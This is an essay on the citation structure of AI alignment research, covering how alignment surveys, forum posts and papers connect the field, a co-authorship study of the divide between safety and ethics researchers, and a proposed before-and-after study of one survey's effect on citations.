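Alignment surveys are mostly unsolicited preprints, so they lack the standing of an Annual Reviews article. McMahan and McFarland's matched comparison is a poor guide to the effect of these surveys, because its control group included ordinary reviews, such as a systematic review of childhood predictors of adult obesity. The comparison therefore measured how much more effect an Annual Reviews article has than similar articles, and an alignment survey looks more like one of the controls. Such a survey may still connect a field, but the comparison doesn't show how much.

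Each survey also has more competition now than in 1990–2016. Smyth and Cunningham (2025), in *Have we reached the beginning of the end for review papers?*, analysed almost 17 million papers from 2000 to 2024. They found that reviews had multiplied in most fields and still attracted more citations than original research, though by a shrinking margin. They also found stronger signs of AI-assisted writing in review abstracts than in other abstracts. If several surveys of the same problem appear in a year, each with its own hubs, they may divide a field's attention instead of focusing it.

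McMahan and McFarland's data came from journals, but much of the alignment literature is published elsewhere. Conference papers made up 47.7 percent of the AI safety documents that Juric and colleagues found in their search up to 2019, and journal articles made up 39.9 percent. According to the LessWrong post *Unintentional AI safety research*, about half of the people who answered a 2022 survey by Thibodeau and colleagues regarded the Alignment Forum as their primary platform for sharing research.

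Kirchner and colleagues (2022), in *Researching Alignment Research*, collected 2,138 Alignment Forum posts and 707 research papers and preprints, and grouped them by the similarity of their text. Theoretical work tended to appear on the forum and applied work in the papers. A survey of only the forum or only the papers would therefore miss much of one kind of research.

Their method is useful for mapping topics, but it can't show whether a literature is split. It might separate two groups that use different names for one failure, even if they cite each other constantly, and merge two that share a word but never cite each other. The researchers made their dataset public, so someone could add the references and links between documents and then look for groups that write about the same problem without citing each other.

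*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) uses close reading by people instead of automated analysis. It starts from four papers with more than 1,000 citations each, including *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, and scores influential alignment papers on their philosophical positions. It uses citations to help choose the papers, but the scores don't record who cites whom. Close reading could still help identify papers on the same problem.

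### The divide between safety and ethics

Roytburg and Miller measured connections directly, by counting co-authors. They found that 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one side. They report in their abstract that 5 percent of papers account for more than 85 percent of the bridging connections. Their results table, however, gives the figure for authors, with the most connected 5 percent lying on 88.1 percent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers.

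When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4 percent. A few prolific authors hold most co-authorship networks together, so the divide explains very little of the concentration. The distances between researchers are more informative. Only 16.9 percent of safety–ethics pairs were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5 percent when the labels were random. For pairs of ethics researchers, the share was only 15.0 percent, so part of the distance comes from how loosely ethics researchers connect to one another.

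Roytburg and Miller based the study's labels on surveys. They read several from each side and compiled 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. They labeled a paper "pure" safety if it matched only safety keywords, "pure" ethics if it matched only ethics keywords, and mixed otherwise. The safety list includes "reward hacking", "specification gaming" and "interpretability", while "transparency" by itself is on the ethics list. Roytburg and Miller give interpretability and transparency as an example of common ground, because both deal with systems whose workings people can't see. Yet two papers on that problem could end up on opposite sides because they used different words for it.

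The surveys therefore helped define the divide that the study measured. The study also tested the keywords on samples of papers that the same surveys cited. The keywords caught about 91 percent of the safety papers and 80 percent of the ethics papers, but this test can't show how well they work on papers missing from the surveys.

The labels also exaggerate the separation between authors. Roytburg and Miller scored authors by combining the scores of their papers. If a safety researcher and an ethics researcher write a paper together, its keywords count for both of them, so at least one becomes "mixed". These data therefore cannot show a direct collaboration between a pure safety author and a pure ethics author. Among authors with at least two papers, 51 percent were mixed, which suggests that authors combine the two vocabularies more than the word "schism" implies.

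None of this shows that safety and ethics researchers work together as much as they should, but the study measured co-authorship, not citation. It also excluded preprints and filtered out surveys that made no new contribution, so its data lacked some of the documents most likely to connect the two sides.

### A before-and-after study of one survey

*Peer Review and the Diffusion of Ideas* (2025) is a useful model for measuring one survey's effect on citations. It tests whether inviting researchers to review a manuscript leads them to cite its author more, following each researcher-author pair from ten years before the invitation to five years after. The comparison group is people whose invitations were automatically declined. Relative to that group, exposure to a manuscript raised citations to its author by 14 percent, or 12 percent after adjusting for earlier connections. The 14 percent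 increase is only about one extra citation a year for every 480 pairs, so a study of this kind needs a lot of data.

Ji and colleagues' 2023 survey would be a good subject because it covers two vocabularies and roughly maps one onto the other. The study could use pairs of works on the same failure, where one work uses the terms inner or outer alignment and the other uses goal misgeneralization or specification gaming. It would compare pairs in which the survey cites both works with pairs of similar age and pre-2023 citation history in which it cites neither. People who don't know which works the survey cites should read each pair to confirm that both works concern the same failure.

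The researchers would then count how many later works cite both members of each pair, in the three years before the survey and the three years after:

effect = (exposed after − exposed before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

If the exposed pairs go from 2 such citations a year to 5, and the comparison pairs go from 2 to 4, we attribute 1 of the 3 extra citations to the survey. As with groups A and B, this estimate is valid only if both sets of pairs were following similar trends before the survey.

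The count should include forum posts as well as papers, because much of the inner and outer alignment literature is on forums. Kirchner and colleagues' dataset could supply some of the earlier posts, but someone would have to collect the later ones. The researchers should also record which names the citing works use and whether those works explain how the names correspond. Otherwise, the researchers might mistake references copied from the survey for a real connection. They should leave out later papers by the survey's authors, who already knew both literatures.

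The survey could also affect the comparison pairs. If it draws attention to the works it cites and away from those it omits, the comparison pairs will lose citations and its effect will look too large. A second comparison group, from a topic that no survey covered in those years, would help reveal this.

The hardest problem is that the survey's writers chose what to cite, perhaps because they could see that a paper was about to become important. Matching on past citations can't fully rule this out. *Literature Reviews and Innovation* describes an ideal experiment, in which a publisher commissions many reviews and publishes a random selection of them. That would waste a great deal of work, but whoever writes the next alignment survey could do something similar with little extra effort. Suppose that, after including every paper they considered essential, they had room for 50 of 80 borderline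 papers. They would have to leave out 30 anyway, and if they chose which ones by lot, those 30 would make a fair comparison group.
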